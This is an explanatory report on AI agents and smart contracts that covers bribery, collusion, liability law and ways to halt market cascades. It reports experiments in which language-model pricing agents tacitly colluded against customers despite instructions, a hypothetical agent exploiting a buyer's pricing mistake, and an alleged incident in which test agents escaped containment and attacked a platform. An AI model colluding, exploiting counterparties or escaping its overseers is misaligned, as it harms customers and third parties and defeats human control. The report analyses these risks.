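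Designers can rule out threats in some cases. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two escrow contracts for a sale. In one, the seller could deploy a second contract that made it rational for the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that had arrived, and so lose a deposit. The other design was safe from such attacks, whoever deployed a contract first. These are mathematical results about rational players, not evidence that anyone has carried out the attack.

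### Contracts that pay bribes

A person who takes a bribe may not do what they promised, and a person who offers one may not pay, and neither can complain to a court. A smart contract can hold the bribe in escrow, which removes one of the practical obstacles to bribery.

Code can also make a bribe extremely cheap. Suppose an oracle asks 101 agents whether a ship arrived on time and reports the majority's answer. Each agent in the majority earns $10, and the others earn nothing. The ship was late, but someone who wants the oracle to say it was on time deploys a contract that promises $11 to every agent that gives the false answer and ends up in the minority.

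If most of the other agents lie, an agent earns $10 by lying and nothing by telling the truth. If most of them tell the truth, it earns $11 by lying and $10 by telling the truth. Lying pays more in both cases. If the others are evenly split, the agent's own answer decides the majority, and it earns $10 either way. So if the agents care only about these payments, they all lie. The contract then pays none of them, because they are all in the majority. The briber has to deposit $550, enough to pay a minority of 50, but gets all of it back.

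This works like the deposit example, except that it harms a third party. The bribe fails if enough agents value honesty, or if they would lose future business once people discovered that the oracle was wrong. The oracle's operators could also promise honest reporters more than the briber offers.

Banning all conditional payments would prevent this, but it would also prevent useful deals. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which one player can either earn 1 for itself or earn 10 for a second player. If the second player commits to paying 5 for the latter action, both gain. A bribe to an oracle has the same form, except that somebody outside the deal bears the loss.

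### Collusion without a contract

Sellers can also cooperate at their customers' expense. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high by watching and reacting to one another, without an agreement. This differs from the correlated behaviour of agents that respond alike to the same news, because each colluding seller sets its price based on what it has learned about its rivals.

In the best-known experiment, Calvano and colleagues (2020) placed two simple learning algorithms in a simulated market where each could see only past prices and its own profits. The algorithms learned to charge more than competing sellers would. If one cut its price, the other responded by lowering its own for a while, and then both went back up. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer repeated the experiment with GPT-4 agents, which also reached high prices without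 communicating. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected the result, and their written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war.

Hadfield and Koh discuss research suggesting that some of the simpler algorithms charge high prices because they stop experimenting with low ones too early, not because they coordinate. Prices move back towards the competitive level when these algorithms explore more. But in Germany, where petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins in places with two competing stations rose only after both had adopted the software.

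The newest experiment, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), tests whether using different AI models would prevent this. It put four sellers in a simulated market, each run by a cheap model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Each product cost 1.00 to make, and competition would have produced a price of about 1.33. Sellers acting as one monopoly would have charged 2.05 and earned 0.20 each per round, but a firm that then cut its price to 1.50 would have earned 0.34 and left its rivals with 0.08. The sellers therefore faced a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which customers benefited if the sellers failed to cooperate.

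The models couldn't communicate, and their only instruction was to maximise long-run profit. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. The GPT sellers made no extra profit, but customers didn't benefit, because the sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly price.

Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets with Gemini tended to be more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini started with high prices and kept them high. Mixed markets with Claude tended to be less collusive, because Claude cut its prices when rivals did. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee also found that Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets, since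 they could charge slightly less and take some of its customers. The firm that raises prices may therefore not be the one that profits, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible.

Telling agents not to collude may not stop them. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested this in another simulated market, where sellers chose how much to produce. According to Lee's summary, a ban in the agents' instructions didn't reduce collusion, but an outside system that enforced the ban did.

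### Collusion enforced by code

Tacit collusion can end whenever one seller cuts its price. A contract could remove the incentive to do so, using the same kind of deposit that made two agents exchange good data. In Lee's market, each seller could deposit 0.20 per round and lose it to the others if it charged less than 2.05. The best possible price cut would gain a seller less than 0.16, so no seller would have a reason to undercut the cartel.

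Landis and Schwartzbach describe their earlier work on a related scheme, in which blockchain users collude against a miner. The miner chooses which transactions to process next, and users normally compete for space by offering fees. The first user deploys a contract that gets that user's transaction processed for free and pushes the others into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users gain on average, and the miner loses the fees. The result is again theoretical, but it shows that a cartel could form without its members meeting or negotiating, because one of them could publish a contract that gives the rest a reason to join.

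Code-enforced collusion might be easier to catch than tacit collusion, because a public contract is a written record of the agreement. Without that record, an investigator has to work out whether high prices come from collusion or just from high costs. The record would help investigators less if sellers kept the contract on a private server or used accounts that nobody could trace to them.

### What decides the outcome

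The deposit contract gives neither agent the advantage of going first because it takes effect only when both have signed, whereas the $90 demand takes effect without the other side's consent. Requiring consent also helps with offers of payment. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that players who can only promise payments without the other's acceptance will not reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But requiring the parties' consent does not protect a cartel's customers, who never see the contract.

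What the agents can verify matters just as much. A threat works only if the victim learns about it in time to give in, so an agent that visibly ignores new contracts before a negotiation is harder to bully, but it would also miss genuine offers. Cooperation needs at least as much information, because an agent must know that its partner is bound and that the contract can detect cheating. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that conditional commitments may require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which companies may not want to do.

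Adding conditions to commitments can prevent some clashes. Suppose each agent in the $100 example binds itself to demand $90 unless the other has made the same commitment, in which case it accepts $50. Two such agents get $50 each instead of nothing. But a flexible agent that meets one of them still gets only $10, and conditions also make it possible to punish a victim for trying to resist, as in the coin example.

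Letting each agent cancel its own commitment would make the commitment worthless. A better rule might allow cancellation only if everyone affected by the contract agrees, with a short pause before any penalty. The deposit contract would still work, because a cheated agent would refuse to give up its partner's deposit. The coin threat would lose most of its force, because the owner would know in advance that if they kept the coin, both players would prefer to cancel the destruction. Two agents stuck with demands for $90 could cancel them and start again.

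The rule would not break up a cartel if only its members could vote, because the sellers owed a price-cutter's deposit would refuse to cancel. It also assumes that the agent making a threat would rather back down than build a reputation for carrying out threats.

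## Who is responsible when a contract executes something nobody wanted?

When an AI agent signs a contract, the law generally binds the person or company using the agent. Getting out of a bad contract is hard. In the leading case, a court upheld trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The law is least settled about outsiders who lose money when one contract sets off others, because everyone in the chain can argue that their own contract worked as written.

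An invented accident illustrates all three problems. A bakery company uses an AI agent to buy wheat, which costs $200 a tonne. A price feed misplaces a decimal point and reports $2,000. The agent offers $1,500 a tonne for 500 tonnes, apparently a bargain, and the seller's agent accepts at once. The bakery has agreed to pay $750,000 for $100,000 worth of wheat. A smart contract takes a $300,000 deposit, nearly all the bakery's cash, so the bakery's automatic payment to a haulier fails. The haulier then misses a loan payment, and a lending program sells the haulier's collateral.

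### Is there a binding contract?

In the US, a deal between two AI agents almost certainly counts as a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

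UETA's official comments assume simple programs and treat an electronic agent as a tool, whose user is responsible for what it does. They also say that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and leave it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

AEI suspects that a court would throw out a contract negotiated by two AI agents, because every US state bars non-lawyers from drafting legal documents for others. A court seems unlikely to do that to an ordinary purchase, since UETA was written to make such contracts possible. The objection is more serious for a company that sells contract-drafting agents to the public.

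In July 2024, the UN's trade law commission adopted a newer template for other countries, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide for legislators. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under the model law, a court can't reject a contract solely because no person reviewed it, its terms are in computer code, or those terms depend on a changing data source such as a price feed.

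Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act it was, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action counts as the act of whoever used the system for that purpose. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the accident, the user is the bakery, even if it rents the agent from a software company. The act is still the bakery's even if the result was unexpected, though the bakery may have a separate claim against the software company.

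The model law deliberately separates attribution from liability. Attribution identifies the person behind the agent's action, and other law then determines what that person owes.

### The trades at 250 times the market price

Contract law lets people out of some mistakes. UETA, for example, can help a person who types 100 instead of 10 into a website that offers no chance to correct the error. But this right belongs to individuals dealing with someone else's machine, so it wouldn't help the bakery, whose own agent made the offer.

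The leading case on mistakes in contracts made by two programs is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which Singapore's highest court decided by four votes to one. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed about 98% of the orders that kept trading going there. On 13 April 2017, Quoine's staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, so it could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing orders for ether against bitcoin.

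Over the next six days the existing orders ran out. Two traders had borrowed ether from Quoine, and the exchange's software regularly simulated a purchase at the prices on offer to check whether they could repay. With hardly any orders left, the simulated cost was so high that the traders appeared unable to repay, so the software began buying ether for them at whatever price it could get.

B2C2, a trading firm, also had a program on the exchange, which based its prices on other people's orders. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running if there were no orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the two borrowers bought about 309 ether from B2C2 for 3,092 bitcoin, which would normally have cost about 12. They didn't have that much bitcoin, so their balances went below zero. Quoine cancelled the trades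 the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's terms described a completed order as irreversible. The company had also posted a notice reserving the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that the notice was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were invalid because of a mistake. Under Singapore law, a court can set a contract aside if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knew.

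The majority doubted that there had been a mistake about the terms, since every program had worked exactly as programmed. The borrowers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would keep working. Even if that mistake counted, B2C2 would have had to know about it, and no one at B2C2 had known about the trades until the next morning.

The judges therefore considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They concluded that he was not trying to exploit a mistake. He had already lowered the price twice, and had chosen it mainly to keep his program running and protect his firm if something strange happened. To know about the borrowers' mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect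 storm of events".

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this test made relief nearly impossible, because a programmer can't foresee a particular accident. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He found the answer obvious because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The majority replied, in effect, that the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm and had not negotiated a right to review each deal before it went through. This reasoning gives traders certainty, but it also let B2C2 keep a windfall worth millions of dollars.

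Even Mance's rule would help little in a cascade. He favoured reversing the trades partly because nobody else had relied on them. He accepted that a court could refuse to undo the original trade if B2C2's program had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer at a normal price. In a chain of machine-executed contracts, the money could change hands several times before anyone noticed. A court also can't reverse a transfer on a blockchain. It can only order the recipient to send the money back, which is useless if nobody knows who the recipient is.

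The case also shows how hard it can be to predict who will bear the loss. Quoine's forgotten update led to the trades, but Quoine became liable because it cancelled them, which broke its contract with B2C2. If it had let the trades stand, the two borrowers would have owed the bitcoin. To recover it, they would have had to sue Quoine, whose terms disclaimed responsibility for such losses.

### When nobody wrote the decision

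The court limited its test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

With an AI agent, there may be no equivalent of Boonen. In the wheat accident, the seller's agent accepted $1,500 a tonne, but nobody wrote a rule telling it to. The developer trained a general model and has probably never heard of the seller. The seller's manager may have typed only "get the best price you can". A court looking for a person who knew that the bakery was making a mistake would find no one.

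Suppose the agent's written reasoning included "The buyer seems to have misread the market, so accept before they notice." A human employee who thought this way would put the contract at risk. Under a strict reading of the Singapore test, the agent's note would not count as human knowledge, and the seller could keep the money. That would reward owners for not reading their agents' records. Singapore law partly addresses this by treating people who deliberately ignore the obvious as if they knew it, but an owner with a thousand agents can honestly say that nobody had time to look.

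Counting the agent's reasoning as its owner's knowledge would close this gap, but that reasoning may be hard to prove. AEI doubts that data logs, model weights or an AI's own explanations would meet legal standards of proof. Mance's test avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have realised, whatever the agent "knew".

The UN model law leaves the question of a user's state of mind to judges, though its drafters considered a rule on it, perhaps one that looked at how the system was designed and put into operation. The law also includes an optional provision, article 8, which countries can choose to adopt. Under it, the seller can't rely on the agent's offer if the bakery could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the bakery did not expect it.

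Any wheat trader should have recognised an offer at more than seven times the market price as an error, so the bakery would have a good case. That case would be weaker if the feed had misplaced decimals before and the bakery had kept using it. The parties can agree to exclude article 8, and sellers with more bargaining power might insist on it. Article 8 protects only the parties to the contract, so it would not help the haulier.

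### Who could owe the haulier money?

The haulier can demand its fee from the bakery, but the bakery is out of cash. The haulier might also want compensation for the collateral it lost. At least four others besides the bakery contributed to the accident. The deployer here is the software company that configured the agent and rents it out.

| Possible defendant | Reason it might be responsible | Its likely defence |
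|---|---|---|
| User (the bakery) | Its agent made the offer | It relied on a reputable service |
| Deployer | It set no limit on price or deposit | The bakery could have set its own limit |
| Model developer | The model did not question a tenfold jump in price | It built a general model and did not choose this use |
| Contract author | The code took the deposit at once, with no way to cancel | Both parties agreed to those terms |
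| Oracle | It reported the wrong price | Its terms exclude liability, and it never dealt with the haulier |

Under US law, the agent itself can't be held responsible. Software can't own property or pay damages, so responsibility has to fall on a user, developer, platform or other legal person, according to an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

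Outsiders usually have to prove negligence, meaning that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Most of the harm in an economic cascade is purely financial, and US courts are generally reluctant to award outsiders negligence damages for such losses, partly because one accident could otherwise lead to endless claims.

### Why a cascade defeats ordinary causation

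Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. In the wheat accident, the haulier would have kept its collateral with a correct price, a spending limit, a more sceptical model or a cancellable deposit. The test therefore identifies everyone involved as a cause and gives no basis for choosing between them.

In a market-wide sell-off, the same test may identify no cause at all. Suppose a loan contract forces the sale of a farmer's collateral if its price falls by 5%, and every $10 million of selling lowers the price by 1%. Sixty agents sell $1 million each, so the price falls by 6%. If any one of them had not sold, the price would still have fallen by 5.9%. Each agent's owner can truthfully say that the farmer would have lost the collateral anyway.

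Courts have sometimes assigned liability without knowing who caused a particular injury. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let women harmed by the drug DES recover damages from several manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. A blockchain records every sale, so a court could easily divide damages by each seller's share. But many of the sellers in a cascade are borrowers whose collateral a program sold automatically, and it would be odd to make them pay damages when they are victims too.

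If whoever started the chain had to pay for everything, their liability would depend on how much other people had borrowed, which they had no control over. A forced sale of $10 million leads to about $11 million of selling in all if the branching ratio, λ, is 0.1, but to $100 million if it is 0.9, even though the first seller did the same thing in both cases. A court might also find the larger loss too remote, since courts usually limit damages to harm that was reasonably foreseeable.

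Fault is just as hard to establish, because the harm comes from how the contracts combine, and usually nobody designed the combination. The Singapore judges found that both sides' programs had worked as intended, and in a longer chain every contract's author could argue the same about their own. A machine-checked proof that a contract meets its specification would strengthen that defence.

A party can still be to blame if it could easily have prevented the whole chain of events, as Quoine could have by checking that its program was still receiving prices. Courts can recognise such carelessness without a new legal theory. They would struggle more with a cascade in which each participant took a small, reasonable risk.

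### New bills and a lawsuit

Several American proposals would make it easier for outsiders to sue the companies that build AI. Three members of the House of Representatives released an outline of the newest, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety requirements for the most advanced AI, backed by civil penalties, and says states could adopt stronger rules. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

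Under this rule, a victim would not have to show that a developer had been careless. The rule fits very well when an agent breaks into somebody's computer, but less well in the wheat accident, because the agent meant to buy wheat, did so lawfully, and took no action "against" the haulier. The courts would have to decide whether an unintended action includes an intended purchase with unintended effects.

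Two other drafts divide responsibility differently. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let a deployer ask the court to dismiss it from a lawsuit if the developer is solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction, unless the deployer is independently liable. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* quotes a definition of AI that includes "other algorithmic or computational methods". Read literally, that could cover an oracle or a lending program that contains no AI model.

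Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill would explicitly cover financial harm. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026), explains that the bill would also make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm. A victim could collect the full amount from either. If a deployer that was 90% to blame went bankrupt, the developer would have to pay the deployer's share as well as its own. This would protect victims, but it could leave a few large AI companies covering the liability of everyone who uses their models.

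California is testing existing law in a suit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after experimental agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

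California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people. It wants a court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

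The case will settle less about economic cascades than its subject suggests, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so nobody has to divide the blame between developer, deployer and user, and because the alleged conduct was a break-in rather than a lawful trade. The nuisance claim could still matter, since it concerns harm to the public as a whole and doesn't require the state to trace each victim's loss through a chain of contracts.

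The question of blame also arises for agents that trade for retail investors, a subject on which US securities regulators faced questions in June 2026. If such an agent sells everything after a fake headline, blame could fall on the customer who chose it, the brokerage that gave it access or the separate company that built the model. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) imagines a similar problem for businesses, in which purchasing agents from rival companies agree on the most they will pay suppliers. Each company could face an antitrust investigation and a separate dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the deal.

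### Strict liability

Strict liability means a defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have long applied it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by the most advanced AI models. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

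The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in its summary of the bill that this would give developers a strong reason to make models safe before release. Victims also wouldn't need to identify which of a developer's thousands of decisions was careless, which they could hardly do without access to its records.

Critics of strict liability usually object that it would discourage innovation. LawAI, a legal research organisation, answers that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That answer is incomplete, because developers don't collect all the benefits. Suppose a model is worth $100 million to its users, earns its developer $10 million and causes $20 million of harm. Society gains from its release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose money and might withdraw the model. The developer could raise its prices, though competition from less careful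 companies might make that difficult.

For cascades, the greater weakness of strict liability is that the haulier or the farmer would still have to prove causation, because it removes only the need to prove fault. The model bill is also limited to catastrophic harm, so it would exclude most business losses.

A narrower option keeps negligence but makes it easier to prove. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes letting a case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model does something closely resembling an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people legitimately expect. This would help the victims of a hack. It might also help those harmed by an agent that acted on a false price, if people had come to expect agents to check a tenfold price jump.

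### Compulsory insurance

Most places require drivers to have insurance so that the people they injure get paid even if the driver is broke. A similar rule for AI agents would have helped the haulier. Insurers could also charge less for agents with spending limits or a second price feed, which would encourage precautions without a regulator having to specify each one.

This works well for separate accidents, whose total cost is about as predictable as the payouts on independent drought policies.

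But many agents may use the same model and price feed. Suppose 10,000 of them fail together once a century, and each causes a $10,000 loss. A premium of about $100 a year per agent would cover the average cost, but $100 million in claims would arrive at once, which could bankrupt the insurer. If it sold investments to raise the money, it might push prices down further and add to the cascade.

Insurers could limit this danger by capping what they pay for any one event, but then victims would be least protected in the worst events. Insurers also have little claims history to set premiums from. Requiring insurance for ordinary accidents up to a fixed amount seems reasonable, as long as nobody relies on it for protection against a market crash.

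### Legal personhood

A more radical idea is to make an agent a legal person, like a company. It could own money, sign contracts in its own name and be sued. The best argument for this is convenience, because the haulier could sue the agent without working out whether the user, deployer or developer was to blame. Personhood might also be the only practical answer if an agent ever had no identifiable owner.

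But a victim can collect only what the defendant has, and most of today's registered agents would probably have very little. If an owner could put a risky agent into a legal shell holding a few dollars, the owner would keep the profits while others bore the losses. Companies already create this problem, but their directors can be disqualified or sent to prison. Lawmakers could require each agent to hold a large reserve, but a reserve or insurance policy would protect victims just as well even if the agent were not a legal person.

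The Future of Life Institute's bill would rule out legal personhood for AI agents, and the guide to the UN model law describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. That seems right for agents that somebody owns and can switch off. A victim still has to find the owner, which a registry linking agents to their owners would make easier. If an agent had no owner, the victim would have nobody to sue, and making the agent a legal person would help only if it had money that a court could seize.

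## Can a cascade be stopped once it has begun?

People can sometimes stop a cascade after it has begun, but they usually have only minutes and must already have the power to intervene. They can halt trading, pause a contract, take over failing positions or reverse transactions afterwards. Halting trading and taking over failing positions work best against chain reactions, while pausing contracts is more useful when many of them act on the same false price. Stopping a cascade early matters because outsiders who lose money have little chance of recovering it in court.

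### Halting trading

In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second trading halt ended the fall in E-mini futures. CME, the exchange where they trade, had designed the halt to stop cascades of stop-loss orders, according to FIA, the futures industry's trade body.

Suppose a contract trades at $100, and a small dip sets off stop-loss orders to sell 300 contracts. Only three buyers are waiting, for 100 contracts each, at $99, $95 and $80. If the orders execute immediately, the last 100 contracts sell for $80, and that price may set off more stop-loss orders. CME's program stops trading for five seconds if the orders would push the price below a permitted range. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, but no trades take place (IFM, 2011). If somebody uses that time to bid $98 for 200 contracts, the price falls only to $98 and the chain probably ends there. In the branching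 formula, the halt lowers k, the price impact of each dollar sold, because more buyers are present when selling resumes.

The real halt lasted five seconds, from 2:45:28 to 2:45:33 p.m. The official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the halt, and that prices then stabilised. CME Group compared the futures market with the stock market, which had no mechanism for such a halt. Stocks and futures had fallen almost together until the halt, but afterwards futures stopped falling while stocks kept falling.

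This is good evidence that the halt helped, although it comes from the exchange that ran the halt and covers a single afternoon. Buyers might have returned anyway. FIA reports that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices soon returned to normal, but that orders were still far fewer than before, so another large sale could have moved the price sharply.

The comparison also shows that a halt in one market may do little for another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same share index, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level by the time the E-mini halt began. Cryptocurrencies would be even harder to protect because they trade on many exchanges. If one large exchange halted trading, forced sales could continue on the others with fewer buyers.

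Trading halts can speed up a fall in prices if traders see them coming, which economists call the magnet effect. US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index has dropped 7% from the previous day's close. Shareholders can't sell during the halt, so some may sell when the index is down 6%. Their sales bring the halt closer and give others a reason to sell.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) produced this effect in a mathematical model and found similar patterns in E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Prices swung more as the market approached the threshold for a halt, and this increase accelerated as the threshold got closer. In January 2016, China introduced a trading halt for falls of 5%. The halt took effect on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly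 abolished it.

Research on the four US trading halts of March 2020 suggests the opposite. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body for stock exchanges, found that traders avoided aggressive trading just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found larger price swings just after trading resumed, but also more buying of the hardest-hit shares.

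Both sets of findings could be right. Prices swing more in any severe fall, so it is hard to tell how much an approaching halt adds. China's threshold was also low for a volatile market, which gave traders good reason to expect a halt. Chen recommends wider thresholds for volatile markets. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering halts by the size of price swings instead of a fixed price level, which weakened the magnet effect in its model. AI agents could strengthen the effect if many of them calculated the same moment to sell, but nobody seems to have tested this.

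### Pausing a contract

A pause function is a switch in a contract's code. While it is on, the contract refuses some or all operations, such as withdrawals, new loans or forced sales. Only certain accounts can use the switch, and they may belong to a company or to a group in which, say, five of nine people must sign. Allen and colleagues report that many organisations run by token holders have security councils of this kind, which can overturn a vote if they suspect fraud.

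In November 2023, the holders of Aave's emergency key paused one of its lending markets after someone reported a flaw. Nobody lost money to the flaw, but for several days users of that market could neither withdraw their deposits nor repay their loans.

Key holders can act before an attack if they get a warning like that one, but they are usually too slow once a cascade is under way. In the March 2026 error on Aave, all 47 forced sales happened within about two minutes. Five people in different time zones would struggle to read an alert, agree on the cause and sign in that time, and a vote of token holders takes days. Allen and colleagues suggest automatic switches that would suspend an AI agent's permissions if it suddenly began spending unusually fast. These would act in time, but they would sometimes stop an agent that had a good reason to spend quickly.

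Freezing one contract can also disrupt others that depend on it. Suppose someone deposits $100,000 of ether with lending program A and receives a token that can be exchanged for the ether at any time. They then use the token as collateral to borrow $70,000 from program B. B counts 80% of the collateral's value, so the loan is safe. A's operators then suspect a bug and pause withdrawals.

While A is paused, ether falls by 15%. The collateral now counts for only $68,000 against a $70,000 debt, so B offers it for sale. Normally a bot would repay some of the debt, take the tokens and exchange them for ether, but it can't exchange them while A is paused, so it doesn't bid. The borrower can't withdraw ether from A to repay the loan either. If ether is down 40% by the time A reopens, B's lenders have $60,000 of collateral for the $70,000 debt, although B's code worked correctly and its operators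 had no say in the decision to pause A.

A freeze by a stablecoin issuer could lock even more people out of their money. A lending program typically keeps all its users' stablecoins at one blockchain address, so an issuer that froze the address to stop a thief would freeze everyone else's deposits too.

Whoever holds the key can also misuse it. A key holder whose own loan was near the limit could pause forced sales to save their collateral, leaving lenders with the loss if the price kept falling.

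### Taking over failing positions

A backstop is a reserve that takes over failing positions so that nobody has to sell them on the open market. Garcia Seuma found that Hyperliquid's backstop absorbed about 63% of forced sales in October 2025. In the earlier example, $10 million of forced selling grew to $100 million because the branching ratio, λ, was 0.9. Suppose a backstop takes over 63% of the forced selling in every round after the first. D, the selling that each fall in price sends to the market, then drops by 63%, so λ drops to 0.33. The backstop takes over about $8.5 million of positions, and total selling on the market falls from $100 million to about $15 million.

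The reserve can do this only while its money lasts. If it runs out, λ jumps back to 0.9, probably when buyers are scarcest. The people who fund the reserve profit if the price recovers, but if it keeps falling, they lose money on a large position. On Hyperliquid, the funders are users who have deposited money in a shared vault.

A backstop can also become a target. In March 2025, a trader let a large bet against a small token called JELLY fail, so that Hyperliquid's backstop had to take it over. Buyers then drove up the token's price, which increased the backstop's losses. The exchange's operators removed the token and closed the bets at a price that spared the backstop those losses. Chitra points out that such emergency measures would be nearly impossible on a fully decentralised exchange.

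### Making the winners pay

When the reserve is empty, most cryptocurrency futures exchanges automatically close profitable positions, which is called auto-deleveraging. In the earlier example, a 12% fall cost a trader $1,200 on a $10,000 bet backed by $1,000. The exchange can close that position and a winning one as if the price had fallen by only 10%, so the winner receives $1,000 instead of $1,200. This stops the chain reaction on that exchange because nothing has to be sold on the market.

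The exchange also has to choose whose winning positions to close. Chitra reports that well over 95% of trading is on exchanges that use a ranking BitMEX introduced in 2016. These exchanges multiply each winner's profit by their leverage, the size of the bet relative to the trader's own money, and close the positions with the highest scores first. The alternative is to take the same percentage of every winner's profit. The table compares the two methods for a shortfall of $100,000, assuming that all three winners have the same leverage.

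| Winner's profit | Loss under the ranking | Loss under equal percentages |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| $99,000 | $0 | $39,600 |
| $51,000 | $0 | $20,400 |

The ranking wipes out the first trader's profit and leaves an almost identical trader untouched. Chitra proved that, under mild conditions, only equal percentages meet three tests of fairness. Traders with larger profits must still have larger profits afterwards, scaling every position and shortfall by the same factor must not change anyone's relative loss, and traders must not gain by splitting their positions between accounts.

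Chitra also proved that no rule can always keep an exchange solvent while also treating traders fairly and protecting the exchange's revenue. Taking profits from the biggest winners restores solvency in the fewest steps, but they are often the customers who pay the most fees, and they may leave. If the exchange spares them, it has to cover the loss itself or take more from other traders.

The problem is worse on larger exchanges. A shortfall is the sum of many failed accounts' losses, so it tends to grow in proportion to the number of traders, while the largest single profit grows much more slowly. If an exchange grew from 1,000 traders to 100,000, for instance, its shortfall in a crash might rise from $1 million to $100 million, and its largest single profit from $5 million to $8 million. Chitra concludes that a very large exchange can't guarantee its most successful trader any fixed share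 of their profits, though that trader won't necessarily lose everything, since others absorb part of the shortfall.

On 10 October 2025, Hyperliquid carried out 34,983 of these closures, affecting 19,337 accounts. By the end of November, the total value of open positions there was still down by nearly half, while rivals including Binance had recovered. Some traders blamed Hyperliquid's aggressive closures, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

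Closing a winner's position can also cause more selling elsewhere, because a fund that loses its protection against a fall in ether this way may sell the ether it owns. Conventional clearing houses can also cut winners' gains, but people make those decisions, and the losses fall on member firms, which can dispute the decisions in court.

### Reversing what has happened

The best-known reversal on a blockchain followed a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. The contract sent a departing investor's ether before it recorded the payment. In June 2016, a thief used a program to withdraw the same money repeatedly before the record changed, taking about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

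The contract's own rules kept the stolen ether locked up for several weeks, which gave people time to debate a response. In July, most of the network's operators switched to new software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could claim refunds. Everyone else's transactions stayed in place. A minority rejected the change and continued running the old version, in which the thief kept the ether. That version still exists as a separate blockchain called Ethereum Classic. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) points out that stopping a single contract required a disputed change to the entire network.

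A split would be much messier today because so many contracts hold stablecoins. Each stablecoin would exist on both blockchains, but its issuer has only one dollar to back both copies. The issuer would have to choose which copy to honour, and lending programs on the other blockchain would be left with worthless collateral.

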